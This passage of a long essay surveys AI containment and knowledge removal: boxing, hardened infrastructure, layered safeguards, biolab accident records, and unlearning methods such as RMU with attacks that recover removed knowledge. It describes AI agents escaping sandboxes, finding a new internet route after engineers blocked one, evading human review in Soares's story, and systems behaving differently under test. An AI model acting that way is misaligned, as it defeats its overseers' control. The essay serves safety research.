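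Today's systems are also not superhuman at everything. To escape permanently, an AI would have to find a flaw, avoid detection, copy its weights and obtain computers to run on, and weakness at any one of these might stop it. But this is less reassuring than it was a year ago, because breaking into computers is now one of the things AIs do best.

One reader of the essay, who had designed a many-layered box several years earlier, thought most such ideas were unlikely to work now that companies run many copies of their chatbots and other developers release open-weight models. The author accepted that open-weight models would need regulation, possibly international. Another objection was that a superintelligence could change the world through subtle suggestions in its answers. The author replied that containment would still give people valuable time to work on alignment. A different reader questioned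 the need for a superintelligence, arguing that a less capable AI could cure aging or explore space. If that is right, people could get much of what they want from systems that are easier to contain.

The essay also claims that partial containment is useful, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic. The first claim is reasonable, as long as people do not take extra risks because they trust the containment. The second is too strong for present systems. ChatGPT's software and instructions made OpenAI's agents far less likely to attack infrastructure, and such a reduction is worth having even if the remaining attempts are dangerous.

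### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Boxing tries to contain the AI itself. People could also put barriers around the things it might attack. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, written for the research institute RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose protecting infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence with safeguards based on limits that apply to any attacker, however intelligent. These limits come from the theory of computation, information theory and the physical world.

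Their example is a secret message that a superintelligent AI tries to intercept. As the AI's assumed abilities increase, the defenders take their keys offline, block radio signals with metal shielding, and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they encrypt the message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, and destroy the key after using it once.

To encrypt a message with a pad, the sender shifts each letter by a random amount. Suppose the AI intercepts the letters QXKD. One possible key turns them back into HALT and another turns them into FIRE. All keys are equally likely, so the AI learns only the length of the message:

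P(message | intercepted text) = P(message).

More computing power does not help, because the missing information is not in the intercepted text.

People are the weak point in containment, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge that an AI might use people to get around the other defenses. But they argue that it cannot be sure of persuading anyone and risks exposure each time it tries. Defenders can also split a secret key between two officers, giving one a string of random digits and the other the key with those digits added to it. Neither officer alone has any information about the key, so the AI has to persuade both.

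Critics reply that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. Metal shielding is useless if someone carries the information out, and so is a code if someone gives away the key. Even the one-time pad is mathematically unbreakable only when used correctly. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had mistakenly used parts of their pads twice.

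The critics also doubt that engineers would have time to test and revise defenses for power stations, water supplies, vehicles and weapons, since this could take many years and AI would continue to improve in the meantime. A superintelligence might also invent a weapon that none of these defenses addresses. Yet the critics see a great advantage in hardened infrastructure, because it would resist any hostile AI, including an open-weight model that a criminal had altered, whereas a box protects people only from the AI inside it.

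Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their idea as a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect containment is possible. They hope that safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" an attack. That hope is most plausible when the safeguards protect a small number of secrets or facilities, where a few well-trained people can follow strict procedures. It is much less plausible when they must protect everything in a modern economy that an AI could turn into a weapon.

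### What people can do with the time

Delay matters because an AI that has spread widely may be very hard to stop. Vermeer examined technical options for countering such an AI and concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. Disrupting the internet would cut off essential services and probably still leave the AI some routes. Building a second AI to hunt the first is a speculative idea, and people might lose control of the second one too. Even imperfect barriers to escape are therefore more valuable.

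The time is useful only to people who have prepared for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to respond to an AI emergency. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

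Containment can also reveal something about an AI, provided that someone is watching for attempts to get past the barriers. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of defenses for AI agents, finds that sandboxing is most effective when combined with other defenses, such as monitoring agents as they run.

### How much protection several layers give

Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries rely on defense in depth, using several protections so that the failure of any one doesn't cause an accident. The protections are usually pictured as stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up.

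Some invented numbers show both the appeal of this approach and its limits. Suppose that a sandbox, a network filter and a human reviewer each fail to stop one escape attempt in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one attempt in 1,000. That sounds safe until the AI makes 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

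Now suppose that 2% of set-ups have a shared flaw that defeats all three barriers. For instance, everyone might wrongly believe that the machine is offline, so nobody turns on the filter or reviews the traffic. The chance that a single attempt succeeds becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

about 21 times as high as before. Adding more barriers of the same quality gives these results:

| Barriers | One attempt, no shared flaw | One attempt, 2% of set-ups flawed | 1,000 attempts in one set-up, 2% flawed |
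|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.00% | 2.1% |

Extra barriers greatly reduce the risk from repeated attempts, but only if they are independent, and no number of them brings the risk below 2%. Halving the share of flawed set-ups would reduce the risk from a single attempt more than adding a hundred barriers would. The risk also grows with the number of set-ups a developer runs. If it runs 50, the chance that at least one has the flaw is about 64%, however many barriers each one has.

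Reducing the number of attempts may be the cheapest improvement. Suppose a monitor notices one failed attempt in ten, and people then end the test for good. In a set-up without the shared flaw, each attempt leads to escape with probability 0.001 or to discovery with probability 0.0999. Otherwise the AI tries again. The chance that it escapes before anyone discovers it is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0999) ≈ 1%,

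even if it would have gone on trying forever. This is the best argument for combining barriers with monitoring, since a weak monitor gets many chances to catch an AI that keeps failing. But it works only if people act on the alert, and OpenAI let its test continue after one.

The calculation also assumes that an AI does no better on its hundredth attempt than on its first. But an AI that learns from failure or reads notes left by other agents will improve as it goes.

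Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that combining safeguards helps less when they share flaws. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. They compared seven methods of aligning AI and tentatively found that many could fail under the same conditions. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard that fails for different reasons to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest.

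This favors containment, because a network filter does not depend on whether training gave the model good aims. Containment can also be combined with safeguards inside the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data. But two of the conditions that Dung and Mai discuss could undermine all these safeguards at once. A company in a hurry may skimp on every safeguard that lowers its model's performance, and a sudden jump in ability may make a model more capable than any of the safeguards were built to handle.

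### What biology laboratories show

Biologists have decades of experience with layered containment. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have double-door entries, filtered air, and low pressure inside so that air flows in when a door opens. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors accounted for 69.3% of the 309 incidents.

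The individual laboratory accidents look similar to the AI incidents. The SARS virus escaped from high-containment laboratories six times after the 2003 epidemic, including four times from the same laboratory in China. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease got out of a British facility through a damaged wastewater pipe. In 2014, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one and sent it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. The first laboratory's physical containment didn't help, because its own staff shipped the virus out believing it was harmless. An AI's output can also do harm when people release it believing it is safe.

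Canada requires laboratories to report incidents, so officials can calculate an incident rate. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures to a pathogen or toxin. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) found 40 exposure incidents that year, or 3.8 for every 100 active licenses, and two suspected infections, so exposure seldom led to infection.

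Skill did not prevent such accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infection, mostly among highly educated people with years of experience. One reason is the number of opportunities for error. In experiments that Garbuglia and colleagues cite, people transferring liquids with a pipette made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps. Even at the lowest rate, someone who performs 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of making at least one error.

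The Canadian figures cover licensed laboratories in general, and *Salmonella* and *E. coli* caused six of the nine infections, so the figures don't measure the failure rate of the most secure facilities. Records outside Canada are less complete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no catalog of accidents is complete, partly because they rely on self-reporting. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. One exception is a leak in Lanzhou, China, that began with expired disinfectant and had caused 10,528 cases of brucellosis by November 2020, according to Garbuglia and colleagues.

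Judging by this record, layered containment makes dangerous research tolerable but not safe. One exposure a year for every 26 licenses may be acceptable for microbes whose infections doctors can treat, but that rate would be unacceptable for an AI whose first escape was irreversible.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks AI companies compare badly with laboratories like these. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she retells the year's AI incidents as virus escapes to show how quickly the public would then demand outside oversight. Virologists work under institutional, local and federal rules, while AI companies largely police themselves. The contrast is weaker in some other countries. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, 32 of the 34 African countries that report having a high-containment laboratory lack biosafety rules or mandatory training.

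AI developers do have some advantages over biologists. They can rerun an escape attempt thousands of times, read what the model wrote during each attempt, and, unlike biologists facing an epidemic, stop every copy on their own machines at once.

Unlike a pathogen, an AI can look for a way out. Suppose a building has 50 doors, each with a 2% chance of a faulty seal. A microbe that drifts to one door at random has a 2% chance of finding a way out. An AI that can try every door has a 64% chance, and it can tell its other copies which door to use.

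## Arguments that dangerous knowledge cannot be separated from general ability

Capability removal is appealing because an AI that doesn't know how to grow a pathogen or break into a network can do less harm when its containment fails. But it works only if developers can remove a model's dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. Critics have four main reasons for doubting that this is possible. These apply both to unlearning and to data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data.

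### Knowledge with good and bad uses

The simplest argument is that harmful and beneficial uses often depend on the same knowledge, so removing it to prevent the harmful ones also prevents the beneficial ones. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the example of a model that loses its detailed understanding of security flaws and then can't recognize or avoid similar flaws elsewhere. They add that a model may need some dangerous knowledge for its own safeguards. To refuse a disguised request for help making a nerve agent, for instance, it has to know roughly what goes into one.

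The strongest version of the claim comes from a critic on an AI safety forum, who argues that unlearning cannot remove dangerous capabilities and keep benign ones because almost all capabilities are dual-use. A system that can choose the right drug for a patient also has the knowledge to choose a harmful one. Comforting someone in a crisis requires an understanding of human weakness that a manipulator could also use. Even the ability to follow instructions accurately is dual-use.

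Deciding what to delete is also hard. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who wants an image model to forget Spider-Man. Deleting the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes for Halloween. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colors red and blue might work, but would remove far more than anyone intended. They compare the problem to building a personal computer that nobody can misuse, and note that a toaster can't design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast. They warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

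The best reply is that the overlap between dangerous and general knowledge varies greatly by subject. Few people legitimately need to know how to make a particular virus more contagious, and a chatbot that helps with homework and contracts loses little without that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data and checking whether the model's general knowledge stayed comparable. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained no more than two terms from a blocklist, so the filter passed them without further review. Most of a general model's training data is therefore far from the subject, although this doesn't settle how much the model's ability in ordinary biology depends on the rest.

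In computer security the overlap is much larger, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws and differ mainly in what they do with them. Barez and colleagues suggest controlling access according to the user, so that security professionals can get information that would be dangerous to give to others. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers could do this with two versions of a model, one complete and one with the dangerous knowledge removed. It would still have to protect the complete version, and the approach would not work for open-weight models.

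### Harmful results from harmless parts

Even if developers remove everything plainly dangerous, a model might still put a harmful result together from what remains. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, which hardly anyone would want to delete. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. These included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse.

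Barez and colleagues think this is a worse problem for capabilities than for facts, because a capability combines many pieces of knowledge. A model might rebuild a method of attack from basic programming concepts. After losing one route to a chemical weapon, it might find another that is harder to detect. They argue for these possibilities but do not test them.

The best measurements concern much more ordinary knowledge. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and tried to remove a single relationship from language models. One target was the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If a model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child. Wu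 and colleagues therefore count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it cannot be deduced from the facts left in the model by any of 48 rules about families.

In tests on four models, four common unlearning methods were good at removing the target fact, a single relationship. But they either left enough information for someone to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

Removing a fact is difficult partly because a model can recover it in many ways. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes six kinds, including following a chain of facts, recognizing the same thing under another name, and ruling out every alternative. The forum critic explains why every remedy has a drawback. If *A* and *B* together imply *C*, a developer who wants to remove *C* can also remove *A* or *B*, but this loses knowledge that people wanted to keep. Disabling the model's ability to draw inferences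 would ruin the model. The developer could also try training the model to reason normally except about *A* and *B*, but neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so such an exception is likely to be easy to bypass or to damage other reasoning.

Choosing carefully what to sacrifice can reduce the cost. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search for the routes by which a model could infer a fact, then remove the cheapest set of supporting facts that breaks them all. They measure how strongly a model holds a route *P* by its confidence *u* in the weakest fact *t* along it:

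*C*(*P*) = min *u*(*t*), over all facts *t* in *P*.

Deep unlearning succeeds when the model's confidence in the target, and the value of *C* for every route, fall to a chosen threshold or below. In the Harry Potter novels, for example, Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister. A model can infer this from their having the same father, Arthur, or the same mother, Molly. Suppose its confidence in the supporting facts is as follows (the numbers are invented):

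| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.95 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.80 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.85 |

To break both routes, the developer has to remove one fact about each parent. The method minimizes the total confidence of the facts it removes, so it picks the two about Ginny, which total 1.65, and keeps the two about Ron. All four total 3.50. Erasing the fact that Ron is Ginny's brother therefore also erases the facts about who her parents are.

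Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this method on two models with about 30 billion weights each. The method made the models forget more deeply than removing the target fact alone, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. But it can break only the routes it finds, and a single search may miss some. Family trees also have few rules. Nobody has a comparable map of chemistry, where the routes to a poison pass through facts that chemists use for other purposes.

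Another reply is that making a weapon takes many more steps than identifying someone's brother, and mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't check its work, it will complete a 20-step process correctly only about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. Missing knowledge is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a reliable reasoner than for a mediocre one, especially if the reliable reasoner can test each step before going on.

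### Working out or looking up what was left out

Developers can filter out only what somebody has written down. Other documents may still contain clues to a removed fact, and the fact usually remains available outside the training data. If a capable system can infer it from those clues or look it up, leaving it out of training achieves little.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models could follow such traces. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single distance identified the city. When asked which city the code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. In another test, models learned how biased a coin was from the results of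 individual flips.

Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they tried on both. But the results were unreliable, and the researchers thought models at the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge, which would take much more complex inferences.

Later work suggests a narrower reading of the city experiment. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports several tests of this kind on an open-weight model. Fine-tuning often did little more than add a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model toward a concept it already had. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, so it needed to learn only that the code name meant Paris. A model that had never learned about Paris would lack that concept. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that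 models can also use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they meet later, but they must have learned those facts first.

Models can now make discoveries by doing research, without having to infer everything from their training data. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system for verifying who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found and verified the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

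Earlier research had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could attack it, and Claude found one. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

No filter could have removed this weakness from Claude's training data, because nobody had written it down. Claude began with an extensive review of published papers. According to the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack is therefore also an example of a harmful result built from harmless parts. To prevent it by filtering, Anthropic would have had to remove much of the mathematics behind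 modern cryptography from the training data. It would also have had to keep the papers from Claude, since a model can often use text it is given even if its training left the subject out.

However, cryptography is an unusually easy field for this kind of discovery because a computer can test a proposed attack. For example, code for the HAWK attack recovers a key from a deliberately weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. Some cryptographic results are much harder to check. Claude took a week to find a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a standard cipher, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

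A model that lacks some fact about how a virus behaves may need a laboratory, living cells and weeks of experiments to discover it. This is a serious obstacle for a criminal working at home, but a much smaller one for an AGI whose developers have asked it to run a laboratory.

### Abilities that an AGI is built to have

The remaining argument is that abilities such as planning, getting around obstacles and predicting what people will do would make an AI with bad aims dangerous, but are also what would make an AGI useful. If so, developers can't remove them and still have an AGI.

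In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2023) makes this case with an invented story. An AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it to drop any line of thought that leads toward deceiving them. It notices that longer lists of instructions bring longer delays. The delays occur because people are reading the lists, but the AI's training stops it from thinking about that. Another part of the AI, which restarts stalled work, restates the problem as an abstract puzzle of the kind it uses for strategy games. The solution is to send the list on a particular weekday, after a dozen or so shorter requests. The AI has found a way around human review without having a thought that it was trained to recognize as deceptive.

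Each step in the story is something developers would want an AI to do, such as looking for patterns or trying a hard problem from another angle. Soares argues that the usefulness of deceiving the operators is a fact about the world, and that a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. Training the AI not to combine its methods in new ways would cripple it. Soares calls the details of the story unlikely. The story shows how deception could arise from harmless habits, but it gives no evidence of how often this would happen.

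In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky makes a related argument about prohibitions. If developers add a penalty meant to rule out an AI's preferred plan and everything like it, the AI may choose the most similar plan that the penalty fails to cover. For example, if an AI is trying to make people happy and its developers forbid it from giving them heroin, it is likely to find some other drug or trick that does much the same thing.

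Yudkowsky expects this problem under three conditions: the AI chooses plans for their results, there are too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the AI doesn't fully grasp what people value. In tic-tac-toe, a rule against playing in the center works because people can check every square. A commenter on the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a real example from a naval wargame, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko several times found a nearby strategy after rule changes blocked its previous one. OpenAI's agents likewise found a new route to the internet after engineers blocked the old one.

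The same forum post asks whether an AI given enough examples of prohibitions could infer the ones that nobody had written. It leaves the question open and notes that the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. Yudkowsky prefers to let an AI use only approved kinds of plan, which is safer but rules out good ideas that nobody has approved. Both proposals leave the AI able to plan. If they work, it is by changing what the AI aims for or what its developers allow.

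Barez and colleagues offer a better defense of removal. They suggest removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as who made it and how developers train and deploy models. The model could still plan, but it would know less about the people it might deceive. Researchers could also test whether a model behaves differently when it knows less about its circumstances. The proposal has the advantage that it targets facts and leaves general abilities alone.

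But a system may be able to work out its situation from what happens to it. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried in 2000 to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect the test environment and pause their replication there, although they knew nothing about Ofria or the test's purpose. Ofria finally succeeded by watching for the unwanted behavior itself and shutting it down when it began.

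Developers can also build AI systems that never had these abilities, such as programs that predict protein shapes, but choosing them means doing without AGI.

### Facts and skills

Removal is more plausible for facts than for skills. Barez and colleagues suggest that a fact is typically localized in a model's weights, while a capability is spread more widely through them. Developers can identify the documents that contain a particular fact, but not those behind an ability that comes from combining language understanding with reasoning, because almost everything in the training data may have contributed to it.

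The best candidates for removal are facts that are hard to guess, have few connections to other knowledge and have few legitimate uses. A model that has never seen a particular ten-digit phone number has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it at random. Bogen and colleagues accept that some dangerous data may be suitable for removal, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. High-school chemistry would not be enough to reconstruct it. Skill at finding software flaws is a poor candidate because it draws on everything a programmer knows, has constant legitimate use, and improves with practice on ordinary code.

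*Digital Metabolism* (2026) proposes to strip the facts out of a model and keep its reasoning. The case rests on gradients, which give the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on a task fastest. Let *g*_F be the gradient for recalling facts and *g*_L the gradient for logical reasoning. A small step of size η that makes the model worse at recalling facts changes its error on reasoning by approximately

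η (*g*_F · *g*_L).

If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, this product is close to zero, and the loss of facts barely affects reasoning. The paper assumes that they are, on the grounds that recall and reasoning mostly use different parts of the network. But the approximation holds only for a small step, and removing a large body of facts takes many steps. Even if the removal succeeded completely, the system would know little but could still reason. It would be less useful to someone making a bomb but would keep the problem-solving habits in Soares's story.

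### Making misuse harder for unskilled people

Defenders of removal can answer that these arguments set the standard too high. Bogen and colleagues note that a US executive order, since rescinded, expressed concern about AI "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Developers can address that concern without making the removal permanent, as long as the model doesn't teach people who couldn't make such a weapon on their own and those people would find it too hard to restore the missing knowledge.

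By this standard, the dual-use argument is much weaker for specialized parts of biology. A company could give the public a model that knows little virology and give vetted researchers a complete one, and relatively few people would lose anything useful. The argument remains strong for computer security, because millions of programmers benefit from a model that understands how software fails.

The danger of harmless pieces of information depends on who combines them. A novice doesn't know which harmless questions to ask, so a model that answers one question at a time is of limited help. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe and lacks only one harmless detail, but that user is hardly a novice. An agent that is given a goal and works out the questions itself is more worrying, because a novice could use it without knowing what to ask.

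The cost of making new discoveries also gives some protection, since few amateurs can spend $100,000 on a problem like HAWK. This protection may not last long. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task keeps falling fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same work would cost about $100 in five years. A lack of expertise may not stop people either. The researcher who worked with Claude on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and Anthropic describes the human input as mostly project management.

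The argument about planning and understanding people is unaffected, because it concerns an AI that acts on its own aims. Such an AI already has the skills that an unskilled criminal lacks. If it is missing a fact, it can try to discover that fact or find a plan that doesn't need it.

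## Experiments that remove knowledge after training

Retraining a model from scratch without the dangerous material would usually cost too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove the knowledge from a finished model, most often with a short round of fine-tuning. These methods looked successful in early tests, but in later experiments a little more fine-tuning, sometimes on text unrelated to the removed knowledge, brought most of it back.

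### How unlearning changes a model

Most unlearning methods make the model worse on the forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, while keeping its performance steady on the retain set, such as encyclopedia articles. They differ mainly in how they make the model worse.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on a text. A common version, gradient difference, adds normal training on the retain set. If *L* stands for the error, the method minimizes

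−*L*(forget) + α*L*(retain),

where α sets how strongly the developer protects other knowledge. The error on the forget set can rise without limit, so nothing in the formula tells the model when it has forgotten enough.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push to forget a text as the model forgets it. The push is 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent, where *r* is the probability the model now gives the text divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. At the start *r* is 1, so the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it falls to about 2% of that strength by the time the text is a hundred times less likely.

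Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal representations instead of targeting its output. Call the representation of a token *h*, and the original model's version *h*₀. RMU picks a random direction *u* and a strength *c*, then minimizes

‖*h*(forget) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖².

The first term pushes the model's representations of dangerous text toward a meaningless pattern, and the second keeps its representations of other text unchanged. When the dangerous subject comes up, later layers then receive noise, and the model tends to produce gibberish.

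Developers can also train a model on wrong answers. For each question, they turn every incorrect option into a statement and fine-tune the model on all of these statements, so that the true answer no longer stands out.

These methods all reward the model for behaving as if it lacked a fact, rather than finding where the fact is stored and erasing it. A model can behave that way by suppressing the fact in its outputs while still storing it.

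### WMDP and the early successes

In 2024, most tests for weapons-related knowledge were private, so outside researchers had no common way to tell whether unlearning worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and computer security. Because publishing questions about actual weapons would have helped attackers, the experts who wrote the test asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms part of it. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the current one has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

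Li and colleagues also had 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that scores on the public test track knowledge that is more dangerous.

They then introduced the method now known as RMU. Its first version pushed the model's representations of dangerous text from those of an "expert" toward those of a "novice", and the random direction came later. It brought scores close to the 25% that guessing would give, with little loss on MMLU, a general test that covers 57 subjects:

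| Model | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion weights) | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi (34 billion weights) | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Two further checks looked reassuring. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the right answers from the model's internal representations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They then ran an automated search for wording that would make Yi answer one dangerous question in each field. The search found such wording for the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. They took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge.

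Unlearning had known weaknesses even then. It sharply lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security, the overlap problem that critics of removal describe. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model. They intended unlearning for companies that keep their weights private, and they had found that fine-tuning could easily disable the protection.

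### Testing whether the information is gone

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact definition of removal, then presents a test to distinguish lost facts from hidden ones.

Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Deeb and Roger count the fact as removed only if the weights would have come out the same had the answer been 1949, apart from random variation in training. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) the weights afterward. The condition is

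*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who considers both years equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. If studying the weights let them pick the right year 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights would hold about 0.53 bits of information about the answer. Removal requires this figure to be zero. Nobody could then do better than a coin toss, however they examined the weights, although a model with no information about a fact may still learn it quickly.

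Nobody can rerun history with a different founding date, so Deeb and Roger estimate the information indirectly:

1. They collect facts that are no help in guessing one another.
2. They divide these at random into a large group, *T*, and a small group, *V*.
3. They apply unlearning to both groups.
4. They retrain the model on *T* alone.
5. They test it on *V*.

Retraining on *T* teaches the model nothing about *V*, so if the model can answer *V* again afterward, its weights must still have held the answers. Retraining on *V* would not have shown whether the facts were still in the weights or had been learned again.

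Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- **Years** asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
- **MMLU** is the general test, with its subjects sorted into ten categories that have little in common.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is a version of WMDP without questions that depend on skill or on the same piece of information as another question.
- **Random Birthdays** gives invented people random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

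They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the final questions. They set the strength of unlearning so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

On the three datasets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy, whichever method they had used. This figure is the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It makes no allowance for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one returns to 53%. The ratio is 53/60, or 0.88. But a model that knows nothing gets 25% on four-option questions, so the share of knowledge that came back is

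(53 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 28/35 = 0.80.

Unlearning would have removed only about a fifth of the knowledge in this case, though that is more than the headline ratio suggests.

Stronger unlearning did not prevent retraining from recovering the knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the dates.

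RMU failed again on Random Birthdays, but the other two methods did better, with recovery ratios below 35%, much of which guessing could explain. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to unlearn because they are stored more superficially than facts learned in pretraining. Many studies of unlearning teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them. If Deeb and Roger are right, such studies make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for knowledge of biology that a model learned in pretraining.

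They also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be present. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining the model on other birthdays quickly restored it to 83%.

The test is better at showing that removal failed than that it worked. A model in which each fact was hidden separately might pass with every fact still in its weights. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it cannot cover a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

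### Recovery from harmless material

Deeb and Roger's attacker has some of the forbidden facts. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that an attacker may not need any. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions. All three had reduced Zephyr's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to below 30%. The attacks then raised it again:

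| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
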